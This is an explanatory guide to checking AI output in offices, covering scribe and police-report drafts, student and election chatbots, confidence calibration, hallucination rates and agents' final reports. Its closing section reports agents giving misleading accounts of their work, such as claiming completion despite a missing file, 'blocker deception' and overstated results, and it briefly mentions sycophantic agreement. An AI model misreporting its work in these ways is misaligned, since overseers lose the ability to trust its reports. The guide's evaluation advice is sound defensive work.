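Studies that directly compare AI notes with clinicians' notes have reached different conclusions. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, reviewers scored 18 pairs of notes, each pair from the same outpatient appointment. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes were better organised and more thorough but slightly less accurate (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83).

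The US Veterans Health Administration found the opposite in a study published in April 2026. Researchers recorded five simulated appointments, and 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from each recording, according to NEJM Clinician. Raters who did not know which notes were written by AI scored the AI notes lower in every respect. The gap reached 23 points on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). The scribes performed worst with background noise and with speakers in masks (The Hospitalist).

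*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a comparison of AI and human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human notes for adults but worse for children.

The studies probably disagree partly because they compared AI scribes with clinicians working under different conditions. The outpatient study used notes that clinicians had made in their ordinary work. In the veterans' study, clinicians wrote from a recording of a simulated patient, presumably without other patients waiting. An AI scribe could easily do worse than the second group and better than the first.

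These studies score notes with a questionnaire that rates organisation, thoroughness and brevity alongside accuracy. A tidy note that names the wrong drug can therefore outscore a messy but accurate one, even though accuracy matters more to the patient.

An office can settle the question for its own work by recording perhaps 20 meetings, with everyone's consent. The worker writes up half of them in the usual way and uses the tool for the other half, checking its drafts as she normally would. Somebody who wasn't at the meetings listens to each recording and lists the important facts before seeing any notes. That person then runs the two-way check on every final note, without knowing which ones began as AI drafts.

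Suppose the list comes to 120 important facts in each half (the results are invented).

| | Worker's own notes | AI drafts before checking | AI drafts after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important facts missing | 18 of 120 (15%) | 14 of 120 (12%) | 8 of 120 (7%) |
| Unsupported statements | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Average time per note | 40 minutes | – | 25 minutes |

The fair comparison is between the first and last columns, since those notes go on file. In that comparison, the tool saves time and loses fewer facts, but it also adds two unsupported statements. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the statements say, since an invented dog does little harm but an invented overdose could change a child's life. The middle column shows how much checking contributes, and therefore what the office would lose without it. A sample of twenty meetings can reveal common errors but not rare ones.

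### Who checks, and how soon

The person who was at the meeting should check first, preferably on the same day, because she can recognise an invented statement without searching for it, as the social worker did with the false reference to suicidal ideation. Newcastle City Council requires practitioners to review the transcript and correct errors and omissions before pasting anything from Magic Notes into the case system.

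But reading the draft can affect her memory. David Ferguson, who leads an association of defence lawyers in Utah, told The Park Record that an officer who reads an AI draft may absorb its details and later testify to them as memories. If she jotted down the main facts and any risks before opening the draft, she could compare it with notes that the tool had not influenced.

A manager who was not there can judge whether a note is clear, but she needs the record to see what is missing. The Heber City police chief expected supervisors and the records department to catch faulty reports, but Adams's results give little reason to think they would. If a note will support a serious decision, such as removing a child or suspending a student, a second person should check the important facts against the recording.

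### Keeping the recording

That second check is possible only if the recording still exists. Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tried an AI transcription tool on calls and then stopped using it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which describes the trial, warns that officers are unlikely to correct such transcripts from memory, because they will not remember the whole conversation, and that comparing a transcript with the audio takes a long time. Finding and playing six short passages from a 45-minute meeting may take only ten minutes.

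The person the note describes may need the recording even more than the checker does. According to *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a person contesting an AI-generated claim in a police record needs the footage, the model version and a log of the model's output. Draft One does not keep its original draft, so nobody can later tell whether a false statement came from the software or the officer.

Recordings of care visits are extremely private, and there are good reasons to delete them. But a sensible minimum is to keep the recording until somebody has finished the two-way check. If the note feeds into a decision that the person can appeal, the office should consider keeping both the recording and the first draft until the appeal deadline has passed.

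### Facts to check every time

Few offices can check every statement in every summary, but some kinds of fact are short, easy to get wrong and likely to cause problems if wrong. The errors in the table come from the California pilot, the Ontario tests and the Ada Lovelace interviews.

| Kind of fact | A real error |
|---|---|
| Names, and who each fact is about | The patient's note listed anxiety medication that belonged to the patient's spouse |
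| Dates and timing | "Have blood drawn in 1 week", when the doctor meant one week before the next appointment |
| Medicines and doses | An instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, which was wrong |
| Statements about risk | Suicidal ideation that the client never mentioned |
| Negations | "No masses found", when nobody in the recording had discussed masses |

Negations need particular care because a single word reverses the meaning, and an invented "no" looks like a reassuring result. A checker can search the summary for "no", "not", "never" and "denies", and look for the matching passage in the record each time. She can then search the record for the same words, in case the summary has dropped one. These searches will miss some negations, such as "she stopped taking it", but they take only a minute or two.

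Checking takes up some of the time the tool saves. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, tried Draft One for 90 days with a setting that plants obvious errors in each draft and requires the deputy to correct them before continuing. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told The Park Record that the office considered the setting essential for making sure deputies read their reports. The time savings were less impressive with the setting on, and the office decided not to buy the software. Heber City's police chief, whose officers were testing the same product, did not know the setting existed.

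## Testing the answers given to students and the public

Students read a chatbot's answers before anyone can correct them, and the same is true of coursework comments that a tool sends straight to students. A deputy, by contrast, can correct a drafted police report before filing it. Staff therefore have to look for errors before students use the tool, by asking it questions whose answers they already know, and keep checking samples of its output once it is in use.

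### Writing the questions

Suppose the registrar has to approve a chatbot that will answer students' questions about university rules. He needs a list of questions with their official answers. He doesn't have to know the rules himself, because the office that runs each procedure can write the answers and cite the section of the regulations each one comes from. The offices should do this before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, because a fluent answer can change a marker's mind about what the rule requires. The questions and rules in this table are invented.

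| Kind of question | Example | Official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | How long do I have to appeal against an exam mark? | 10 working days |
| Reworded | got my mark today, can i still challenge it next week?? | Yes, next week is within the 10 days |
| Hard | I was in hospital when the appeal deadline passed. Is it too late? | Perhaps not: section 9 allows late appeals with medical evidence |
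| Recently changed | How many times can I resit a module? | Once (twice until this September) |
| False assumption | Which form do I use to appeal because I disagree with the marker's judgement? | None: the rules don't allow appeals on that ground |
| No answer in the rules | Will I hear about my appeal before graduation? | The rules set no date, so ask the appeals office |

The ordinary questions should come from real enquiries, such as old emails to the student office, and keep the students' wording. Researchers who tested seven chatbots before the US midterm elections similarly took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact phrasing (Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*).

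Recent rule changes are worth testing with several questions, because the old rule may be common in the training text and may still appear on an outdated web page. In 2024 the magazine Entrepreneur asked New York City's business chatbot whether shops must display the full price, including any credit card surcharge, before checkout. The chatbot said no, although a law requiring this had taken effect that February.

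The registrar should ask each question at least three times, starting a new conversation each time, because a single right answer may be luck. If many students have another first language, he should ask the questions in that language too. In the midterms test, 32% of Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error message or nothing, compared with 14% of answers to the same questions in English.

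### Marking the answers

The marker compares each answer with the official one and gives it one of five marks. These results are invented.

| Mark | Answers (of 60) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 46 | "You have 10 working days" |
| Wrong | 4 | "You have 15 working days" |
| Out of date | 2 | "You may resit a module twice" |
| Incomplete | 5 | Mentions late appeals but leaves out the medical evidence |
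| Declined | 3 | "I can't help with that", although section 9 has the answer |

Wrong and outdated answers need different fixes. Fixing an outdated answer often means removing an old document from the collection the chatbot searches. A refusal counts as correct if the rules contain no answer, and it is more useful if it sends the student to the right office. Without a separate mark for refusals, a chatbot that declined every question would appear to make no errors.

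Incomplete answers are easy to overlook because every statement in them may be true. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, recorded them separately. Of the answers to its general questions in English, 6% were inaccurate, 6% were outdated, and 16% were incomplete or unclear. Another 16% were accurate but left out useful information, such as a deadline or a way of proving identity. A marker who looked only for false or outdated statements could have missed the two larger groups.

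The States United Democracy Center (2026), a US nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 answers about elections from late 2025 and early 2026. In its 2026 follow-up in three states, both models' error rates had fallen to zero, according to CyberScoop. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT who was running in the primaries for governor, its list was incomplete 88.9% of the time.

It also helps to record how much harm an answer could do. In the midterms test, 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, but only 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. A university could record whether a student who followed the answer would lose a right, money or a place on a course.

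### How many questions to ask

A short test can easily miss a serious problem. If 14% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, each question has an 86% chance of getting an acceptable answer. The chance that 20 questions in a row do so is

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%

A registrar who asked 20 questions and found no errors could therefore reasonably think that the error rate is below 14%, but could not conclude that it is close to zero. The table gives the same calculation for lower rates. Its last column gives the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

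| True error rate | No errors in 20 questions | No errors in 60 | No errors in 300 | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 20 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | Under 0.1% | 59 |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 0.2% | 149 |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 5% | 299 |

If a chatbot answers 60 questions without an error, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, because a chatbot with that rate would get all 60 right about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, in this case 3 ÷ 60 = 5%. The shortcut works well for tests of 30 or more questions, but only if there were no errors.

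In the registrar's invented test, six of the 60 answers (10%) were wrong or out of date. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%. This estimate is precise enough to justify keeping the chatbot offline, but far too imprecise to show that a rival product with four errors in 60 is better.

The arithmetic assumes that the questions are independent. Asking 20 questions in three wordings each produces 60 answers, but a chatbot that has the wrong rule will probably get all three wordings wrong, so the test may be little more informative than asking each question once. The arithmetic also assumes that the questions resemble what students will ask. A set full of questions about hospital stays and abolished rules is good for finding faults, but it will exaggerate how often an ordinary student gets a wrong answer. The registrar should therefore report the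 results for ordinary questions separately and use only those to estimate the error rate.

### New York's business chatbot

New York City announced its chatbot for business owners in October 2023, as part of a website it described as still in beta, meaning unfinished but open to the public (City of New York, 2023). The chatbot cost nearly $600,000, according to Route Fifty's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised "trusted information" from 2,000 of the city's web pages.

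In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, a news site, asked the chatbot about rules for businesses and found that it advised owners to break the law. For example, it gave wrong answers about employees' tips and discrimination. City staff could have found these errors before launch by asking similar questions and checking the answers against the official rules, which they had access to.

The city left the chatbot online, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot*. Adams acknowledged the problems but argued that it needed real-world use to improve. Visitors to the site now saw advice to "not use its responses as legal or professional advice", according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The warning was odd because the tool was meant to tell people the rules, and it left business owners to check the answers themselves.

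At a council hearing in October 2024, council member Erik Bottcher asked how accurate the chatbot had become. Alex Foard, from the city's technology office, replied that the city had made improvements but could not quantify them, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024). The city could have measured the improvements by asking the chatbot the same set of questions after each change.

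In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "unusable" and proposed scrapping it to help close a $12 billion budget gap. It was offline by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### GOV.UK Chat

The British government first tested its chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in a limited pilot. The Government Digital Service reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (January 2024) that nearly 70% of users found the answers useful. However, the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and a few contained hallucinations. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

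The pilot shows why an office should not rely on thumbs-up ratings to measure accuracy. A user who asks about a tax deadline usually doesn't know the answer, so a clear and friendly reply with the wrong date may get a thumbs-up.

### Seven chatbots and the midterms

The 13.9% error rate on voting logistics is an average across seven chatbots and search tools, which differed widely. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner report that about a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. An organisation would learn little from the average alone about the product it was planning to buy.

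NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface instead of the ordinary website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because the same model can behave differently with different instructions and search tools. A university can avoid this dispute by testing its chatbot on the page where students will use it, with the same settings, and recording the date and product version. Microsoft's reply is a reason to repeat the test, since an improvement after October could make the October figure out of date.

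### Feedback on a statistics exam

In January 2024, 70 students at LMU Munich took a mock exam in introductory statistics, and GPT-4 wrote a comment on each of their answers. The software gave the model the question, the marking guidelines and the correct solution. Even so, 167 of the 2,389 comments (7%) contained at least one error, as Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) report in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*

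The errors mostly affected students who had answered incorrectly. About 11% of comments on wrong answers contained an error, compared with less than 3% of comments on right answers, so the students who most needed a correct explanation were about four times as likely to get a faulty one.

Some errors were annoying but easy for a student to spot. Ten students correctly wrote that spending on holidays rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, and the model told them that the answer was really 30 cents. In a question about dogs and cats, it added birds and fish.

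Other comments contained a plausible explanation of the wrong thing. One question recorded whether a household had any children, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. In 30 comments the model treated this as the number of children, which changes the meaning of the result. In 14 others it displayed one formula for a statistical test and explained a different one. To notice either mistake, a student would need to understand the point the comment was supposed to teach. Herklotz and colleagues add that students probably don't expect false information from a tool their lecturer gives them. In a survey after the course, 93% of those who had used the tool rated its feedback as useful.

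The errors were also concentrated. Thirteen of the 38 exercises had none, while two had 64 between them, including 34 comments that relied on an earlier table after the exam had introduced a new one. A lecturer who read 60 comments on one of the 13 error-free exercises would have concluded that the tool was excellent. It is better to read a few comments on every exercise, mostly on wrong answers, before students see any. A lecturer can get these comments by submitting typical wrong answers from a previous year.

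### Chatbots that teachers set up themselves

Many teachers now build chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language. A teacher might tell a writing-coach chatbot to ask for the student's main argument before commenting on the essay. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied 900 conversations between 35 such chatbots and their intended users, mostly students in higher education. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. The chatbot skipped a step the teacher had required in 53.8%, and broke a restriction, such as a limit on what it could do for the student, in 16.6%.

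To test a teaching chatbot, the teacher has to play a student for a whole conversation, because a list of factual questions would reveal few of these failures. She should tick off the required steps on a list as they happen. She should do this once as a cooperative student, and then again as one who ignores its questions and demands the answer.

The researchers also tested a fix: software that extracts the teacher's requirements from the instructions, keeps them available throughout the conversation, and gives the model extra guidance on six common failures. Two hundred college students then acted as users, half with the original chatbots and half with the modified ones. Incorrect content fell from 10.3% to 2.1% of conversations, but skipped steps remained common, falling from 43.9% to 32.2%.

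### Lower error rates

Some studies have found far fewer errors. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) examined an assistant that answered questions on three computing courses at the Colorado School of Mines, using materials chosen by the teaching staff. The researchers judged a sample of 600 conversations from spring 2024 and rated 92.33% of the answers correct and helpful, 5.5% unhelpful or off the point, and 2.17% (13 answers) wrong. The authors developed the assistant themselves, and four of the five are affiliated with a company, HiTA AI, so an independent repeat of the study would be valuable.

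*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports the lowest error rate, from a trial in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025. A model trained for teaching drafted messages to pupils aged 13 to 15 who had made a mistake in mathematics. Human tutors read every draft and could approve, edit or replace it. They approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. After the trial, tutors reviewed the drafts that had been edited or rewritten and found five factual errors, equal to about 0.1% of all drafts.

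Pupils helped by the model under a tutor's supervision answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those helped by a human tutor alone, although the uncertainty range for that difference includes a small disadvantage. This is good evidence for supervised tutoring, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the model's drafts had gone straight to pupils, because tutors changed a quarter of them, often to stop the model from asking another question after a pupil had lost patience.

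### Why the rates differ so widely

The next table also includes a Forum AI study of four leading chatbots, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

| Study | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LearnLM trial | Factual error in a draft that a tutor had changed | 0.1% of drafts |
| Colorado course assistant | Erroneous answer | 2.2% of sampled answers |
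| Munich exam | Any error, including wording that could mislead a beginner | 7% of comments |
| *EduWild* | Incorrect content anywhere in the conversation | 10.1% of conversations |
| Midterms test | Wrong or outdated answer about voting logistics | 13.9% of answers |
| Forum AI | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% of answers |
| Forum AI | Failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% of answers |

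The two Forum AI figures describe the same answers, so the whole difference between them comes from the definition of failure.

An error rate also depends on whether the unit is a message or a conversation, and a supplier could truthfully advertise either rate. If a chatbot made an error in 1% of its messages, about 10% of conversations with ten of its messages would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10).

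Error counts also depend on who checks the answers and which answers they check. In the LearnLM trial, tutors reviewed only the 926 drafts they had changed, so any errors in the 2,691 they had approved went uncounted. Because people often miss plausible errors, there were probably more than the five the tutors found. But even if they had caught only one error in ten, the total would be 50, which is still a low 1.4% of all drafts.

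The tasks differed most of all. The LearnLM model received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind it, and its drafts often asked the pupil a question instead of stating facts. The voting chatbots had to find local rules. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) points out that registration deadlines, postal voting procedures and polling places differ between states and even between precincts, and change with every election. Newer models tend to make fewer errors, and the Munich exam used a 2023 version of GPT-4. But the voting tests found some of the highest error rates in products from 2026, so new models can still get local rules wrong when those rules change often.

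A university chatbot is more like the voting chatbots than the mathematics tutor, because it answers questions about local rules that change every year. A low error rate in a tutoring trial is therefore weak evidence that a university chatbot will give students the right appeal deadline.

### Checking after launch

A chatbot that passed in August can fail in October if the supplier has changed the model or the university has changed a rule. The registrar should rerun the whole test set after any such change and before the busiest weeks. He should update the official answers first, or he will mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

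He also needs a random sample of real conversations, with names removed, because students ask things that nobody thought to put in the test. Fifty a month would be a reasonable start. Complaints are worth reading too, but they come only from students who noticed something was wrong, so they cannot replace the random sample. A reviewer should read the student's question and decide what the student wanted to know before reading the answer. Otherwise she will approve true answers to the wrong question, such as the bursary deadline given to the student who wanted to appeal against an exam mark.

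Another language model can help with the marking if staff check its marks first. Liu, Xiao and colleagues had two people mark the same 45 conversations independently and settle their disagreements, then compared the model's marks with theirs. Agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They let the model mark the rest only after this check. A university could do the same with its own conversations and keep marking a few by hand each month, including some that the model has passed.

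A chatbot needs to be tested again after a fault is repaired, because the repair may cause new faults. In *EduWild*, the repaired chatbots made fewer errors but gave answers away too early in 9.8% of conversations, up from 6.0%. With only 100 conversations in each group, that rise could be due to chance. A teacher who reran only the questions that had failed would have missed the rise.

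## Deciding how far to trust a confident answer

Unlike people who test chatbots, staff who use one every day usually don't have official answers to compare with its replies. They can't look up everything, so they have to choose which answers to check. Many choose by how sure an answer sounds. This makes sense only if answers that sound surer are right more often, and a simple record can show whether they are.

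### A record of 100 answers

In this invented example, a council housing officer asks a language model 100 questions about tenancy rules over several months. Each time, she also asks how likely its answer is to be right and writes down the percentage. The council's lawyers then tell her whether each answer was right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
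| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 points |

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. With perfect calibration, 45 of the 50 answers at 90% would have been right, but only 35 were. To get the average gap, the officer multiplies each gap by that group's share of the answers and adds the results:

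0.50 × 20 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.20 × 0 = 13 percentage points

Ten of the 13 points come from the answers at 90%, the ones she would have been most tempted to leave unchecked. For questions like these, she should read "90%" as "about 70%".

Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, point out that it ignores the direction of each gap. If a tool's confidence was 20 points too high on half its answers and 20 points too low on the other half, the average gap would be 20, even though its average confidence would match its accuracy. The officer should therefore note whether the confidence was too high or too low in each gap.

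Small groups of answers can mislead her. If answers at 90% really were right nine times in ten, she would see 35 or fewer right out of 50 less than once in a thousand such records, so that gap is almost certainly real. But a perfectly calibrated tool would get 18 or fewer right out of 30 at 70% about one time in six, so that gap may be due to chance. She also has to check every answer or a random sample, because if she records only the answers that looked odd, the tool will probably seem worse than it is.

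The same method works when confidence is expressed in words rather than percentages. The bursary officer who found that claims made with "definitely" were right in 30 of 40 letters was measuring calibration.

### Often wrong but well calibrated

A model can be wrong often without being overconfident. Half of the answers given with 50% confidence were wrong, but they were still perfectly calibrated because the officer could expect that many errors. Another model might be right 950 times in 1,000 and state 99.9% confidence every time. She would expect one error and get 50. She would probably still prefer the more accurate model, but its confidence would be a bad reason to stop checking its answers.

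She also can't tell from good calibration alone which answers to check. If the model had given 63% for all 100 answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, since 63 of them were right, but the figure wouldn't have helped her choose between them. To help her choose, the model has to give right answers higher percentages than wrong ones.

She can measure this by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, which makes 63 × 37 = 2,331 pairs. The right answer has the higher percentage in 950 pairs, and the two percentages are equal in 841. Counting ties as half, the right answer comes out ahead in

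(950 + 841 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,331 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

The percentages in her record are only slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones than a coin toss, which would give 50%.

### The tone of the prose

Readers who go by the wording do about as badly. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions each, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Participants scored between 59% and 60% on the measure above, while the models' internal probabilities, which ordinary users rarely see, scored between 75% and 78%. So the models contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach readers through the prose.

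The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The results show how people interpret confidence, but the models' answers were right only 50–63% of the time, and that figure is not a guide to how accurate models are today.

In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-4o's long explanations were typically 95 words and its short ones 24, while the barest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants followed the wording closely and gave the "not sure" answers lower ratings. They also gave longer explanations higher ratings, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

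Length can affect formal grading too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, explains that long answers to its health questions have more chances to meet the marking criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. A housing officer can't make that adjustment, but to compare two answers fairly, she can ask for each in two sentences.

The second experiment also shows how easily a model's tone can change without its accuracy changing. For a physics question about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 produced "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", depending on the instruction. The answer was correct both times. A supplier can make a chatbot sound confident or cautious in the same way, so a buyer should ask whether its hedging reflects a measure of the model's uncertainty or just a tone the supplier chose.

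Hedging helps when it reflects real uncertainty. Steyvers and colleagues picked out the ratings for which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, participants made more accurate estimates and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the researchers selected these ratings afterwards, and no participant received matched wording throughout.

Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. If a model says "not sure" in the right places, the housing officer can see when to look something up, but she still needs a source to check.

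A disclaimer under every answer may remind the officer to check, but it can't help her decide which answers to check first. If all 100 answers in her record had ended with "Please confirm this with a qualified adviser", the line would have appeared under the 63 right answers as well as the 37 wrong ones.

### A percentage the model states when asked

A model normally produces a confidence percentage the same way it produces "I'm fairly sure", by predicting text, even though the percentage looks more precise. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, cite earlier work in which the percentages models gave usually fell between 80% and 100%. They tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions, from high school to expert level.

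Claude 3 Sonnet got 89.7% of high-school biology questions right, with an average gap of 2.3 points between confidence and accuracy. On expert physics it got 28.9% right, and the gap was 55.6 points. The gap grew almost as much as accuracy fell, so the model's stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o did better overall but showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 2.9 points on high-school biology and 48.5 on expert chemistry.

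Newer models may be better at this, but any model's good record on easy questions is weak evidence that it will answer hard ones correctly. If the housing officer's 100 questions were mostly about rent, she should start a new record for questions about eviction.

Asking for the estimate separately sometimes helps. Xu and colleagues showed the models ten questions at a time and asked only how many they could answer correctly. They asked for the answers separately. Across the nine sets of questions, GPT-4o's average gap fell from 23.2 points to 13.2. (The paper reports a larger improvement, but it appears to have swapped the averages for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet.) The method made calibration worse on some easy sets. Because it gives one figure for the whole batch, it may warn the officer that a topic is difficult, but it won't show her which answer is wrong.

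Role-play also changes the percentage. Xu and colleagues found that models stated higher confidence when told to answer as an expert and lower confidence when told to answer as a layman, though their accuracy stayed about the same. Many guides to writing prompts recommend opening with "You are an expert in housing law". An officer who follows this advice may get more confident answers that are no more likely to be right.

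### Agreement between repeated answers

A checker can also ask the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and compare the facts in the answers. Differences in phrasing don't matter, so "14 days" and "two weeks" count as agreement.

This method exposed the guesses about Adam Kalai's birthday, since three attempts gave three dates. In the test where Gemini 3 Pro answered every question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed, it dropped roughly 30 answers per 100 questions. Only about ten of those had been right, so disagreement was a strong warning. Agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, since about 13% of the answers it kept were wrong.

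A model can make the same mistake for the same reason each time it is asked. If the council's chatbot retrieves last year's allocation policy, five attempts will probably give the same outdated rule. Agreement measures only how much a model's answers vary, so answers that agree can still be false.

Xu and colleagues also estimated confidence from three repeated answers. For all three models, the average gap was wider than when they asked for a percentage. They report setting the models to minimise randomness. If that setting also applied to the repeated answers, the answers would have agreed almost automatically. Some office tools may use similar settings, which the housing officer usually can't see.

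A model's repeated answers also do not always match the percentage it states. Hu and colleagues describe models that are told a coin is biased to land on heads 70% of the time. The models can repeat that figure correctly, but their simulated tosses do not come up heads 70% of the time. If a model tells the officer it is 95% confident but gives three different notice periods when asked repeatedly, she should give more weight to the disagreement than to the percentage.

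Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a poor substitute for asking again in a new one. Suppose the chatbot says that a tenant may keep a dog, and the officer replies, "I thought pets needed written consent." It apologises and agrees with her. This may be a real correction or sycophancy, and she cannot tell which from the conversation alone. If it had stuck to its answer, that would not have proved much either. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation ("What do the rules require before a tenant gets a dog?") at least keeps her opinion from influencing the answer, and she can settle the matter by checking the tenancy agreement.

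### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

Scores from 2024 and 2025, including o4-mini's on SimpleQA, are now out of date. *All evaluations*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has more recent results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

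Gemini's 4% hallucination rate on this test means that, of the questions it failed to get right, it gave a wrong answer to 4% instead of declining. It does not mean that 4% of all its answers were wrong. A model can therefore score well by declining whenever it doesn't know the answer, which probably explains why LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next-lowest rate, at 8%.

Two invented models show how the ranking can depend on which figure is used. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for declining to answer, as Artificial Analysis's net score does.

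| Results on 100 questions | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 55 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Declined | 8 | 43 |
| Hallucination rate | 12 ÷ 20 = 60% | 2 ÷ 45 ≈ 4% |
| Net score | 68 | 53 |
| Share right among answers given | 80 ÷ 92 ≈ 87% | 55 ÷ 57 ≈ 96% |

The bold model has better accuracy and a better net score. But someone deciding whether to rely on an answer they have received needs the last row, where the cautious model does better. A supplier who quotes any of these figures should be able to provide the counts of right, wrong and declined answers, from which a buyer can calculate the other figures.

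OpenAI tests its models on real ChatGPT conversations in which users reported a factual error. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, made substantially fewer errors on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI warns that models are unusually likely to hallucinate in these conversations, so the results can be used to compare the two models but not to estimate how often either is wrong in ordinary use.

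A newer version of a model isn't always better. Developers who tried GPT-6.2 at its launch in November complained of more hallucinations, according to the Chinese technology publication 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Complaints in launch week are weak evidence, but they give the housing officer good reason to start a new record when her product changes models.

### Reports of finished work

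Many offices now use models as agents, which can open files, run searches and carry out a series of steps without supervision. An agent usually finishes by writing a short report of what it did. A claim in that report, such as "I have checked all 12 files", can be wrong in the same ways as any other confident answer.

Suppose the housing officer asks an agent to combine 12 monthly repair spreadsheets into an annual total. The June file is missing, so the agent adds up the other 11 and reports that the annual total is ready. Every monthly figure may be correct, but the total is too low, and she has no reason to suspect it from the agent's message.

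OpenAI tested for this kind of failure by giving models a task that would normally need a web search, disabling the search tool, and counting how often the models failed to admit the problem in their final message. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, OpenAI counted misleading final messages on coding tasks, including false claims to have completed or verified something. GPT-5.6 Sol produced about four times as many as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonest reports and left out the standard instructions that its products include, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

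The next models did not continue this improvement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page on "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An office can try something similar by ending each request with "List every file you could not open and every step you did not finish", though a blank list doesn't prove that the work is complete.

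An agent can also overstate a result. Suppose the officer asks whether a new booking system has shortened the wait for repairs, and the average wait has fallen only from 21 days to 20. The agent might report "a clear improvement", and a manager who receives only the report couldn't see how small the change was.

The housing officer should therefore check the files before she reads the agent's message. She can count the months in the output, compare one month's total with the original spreadsheet, and open any document the agent was supposed to change. If the agent reports that it "ran the checks", she can ask for the results of each check and repeat one of the checks.

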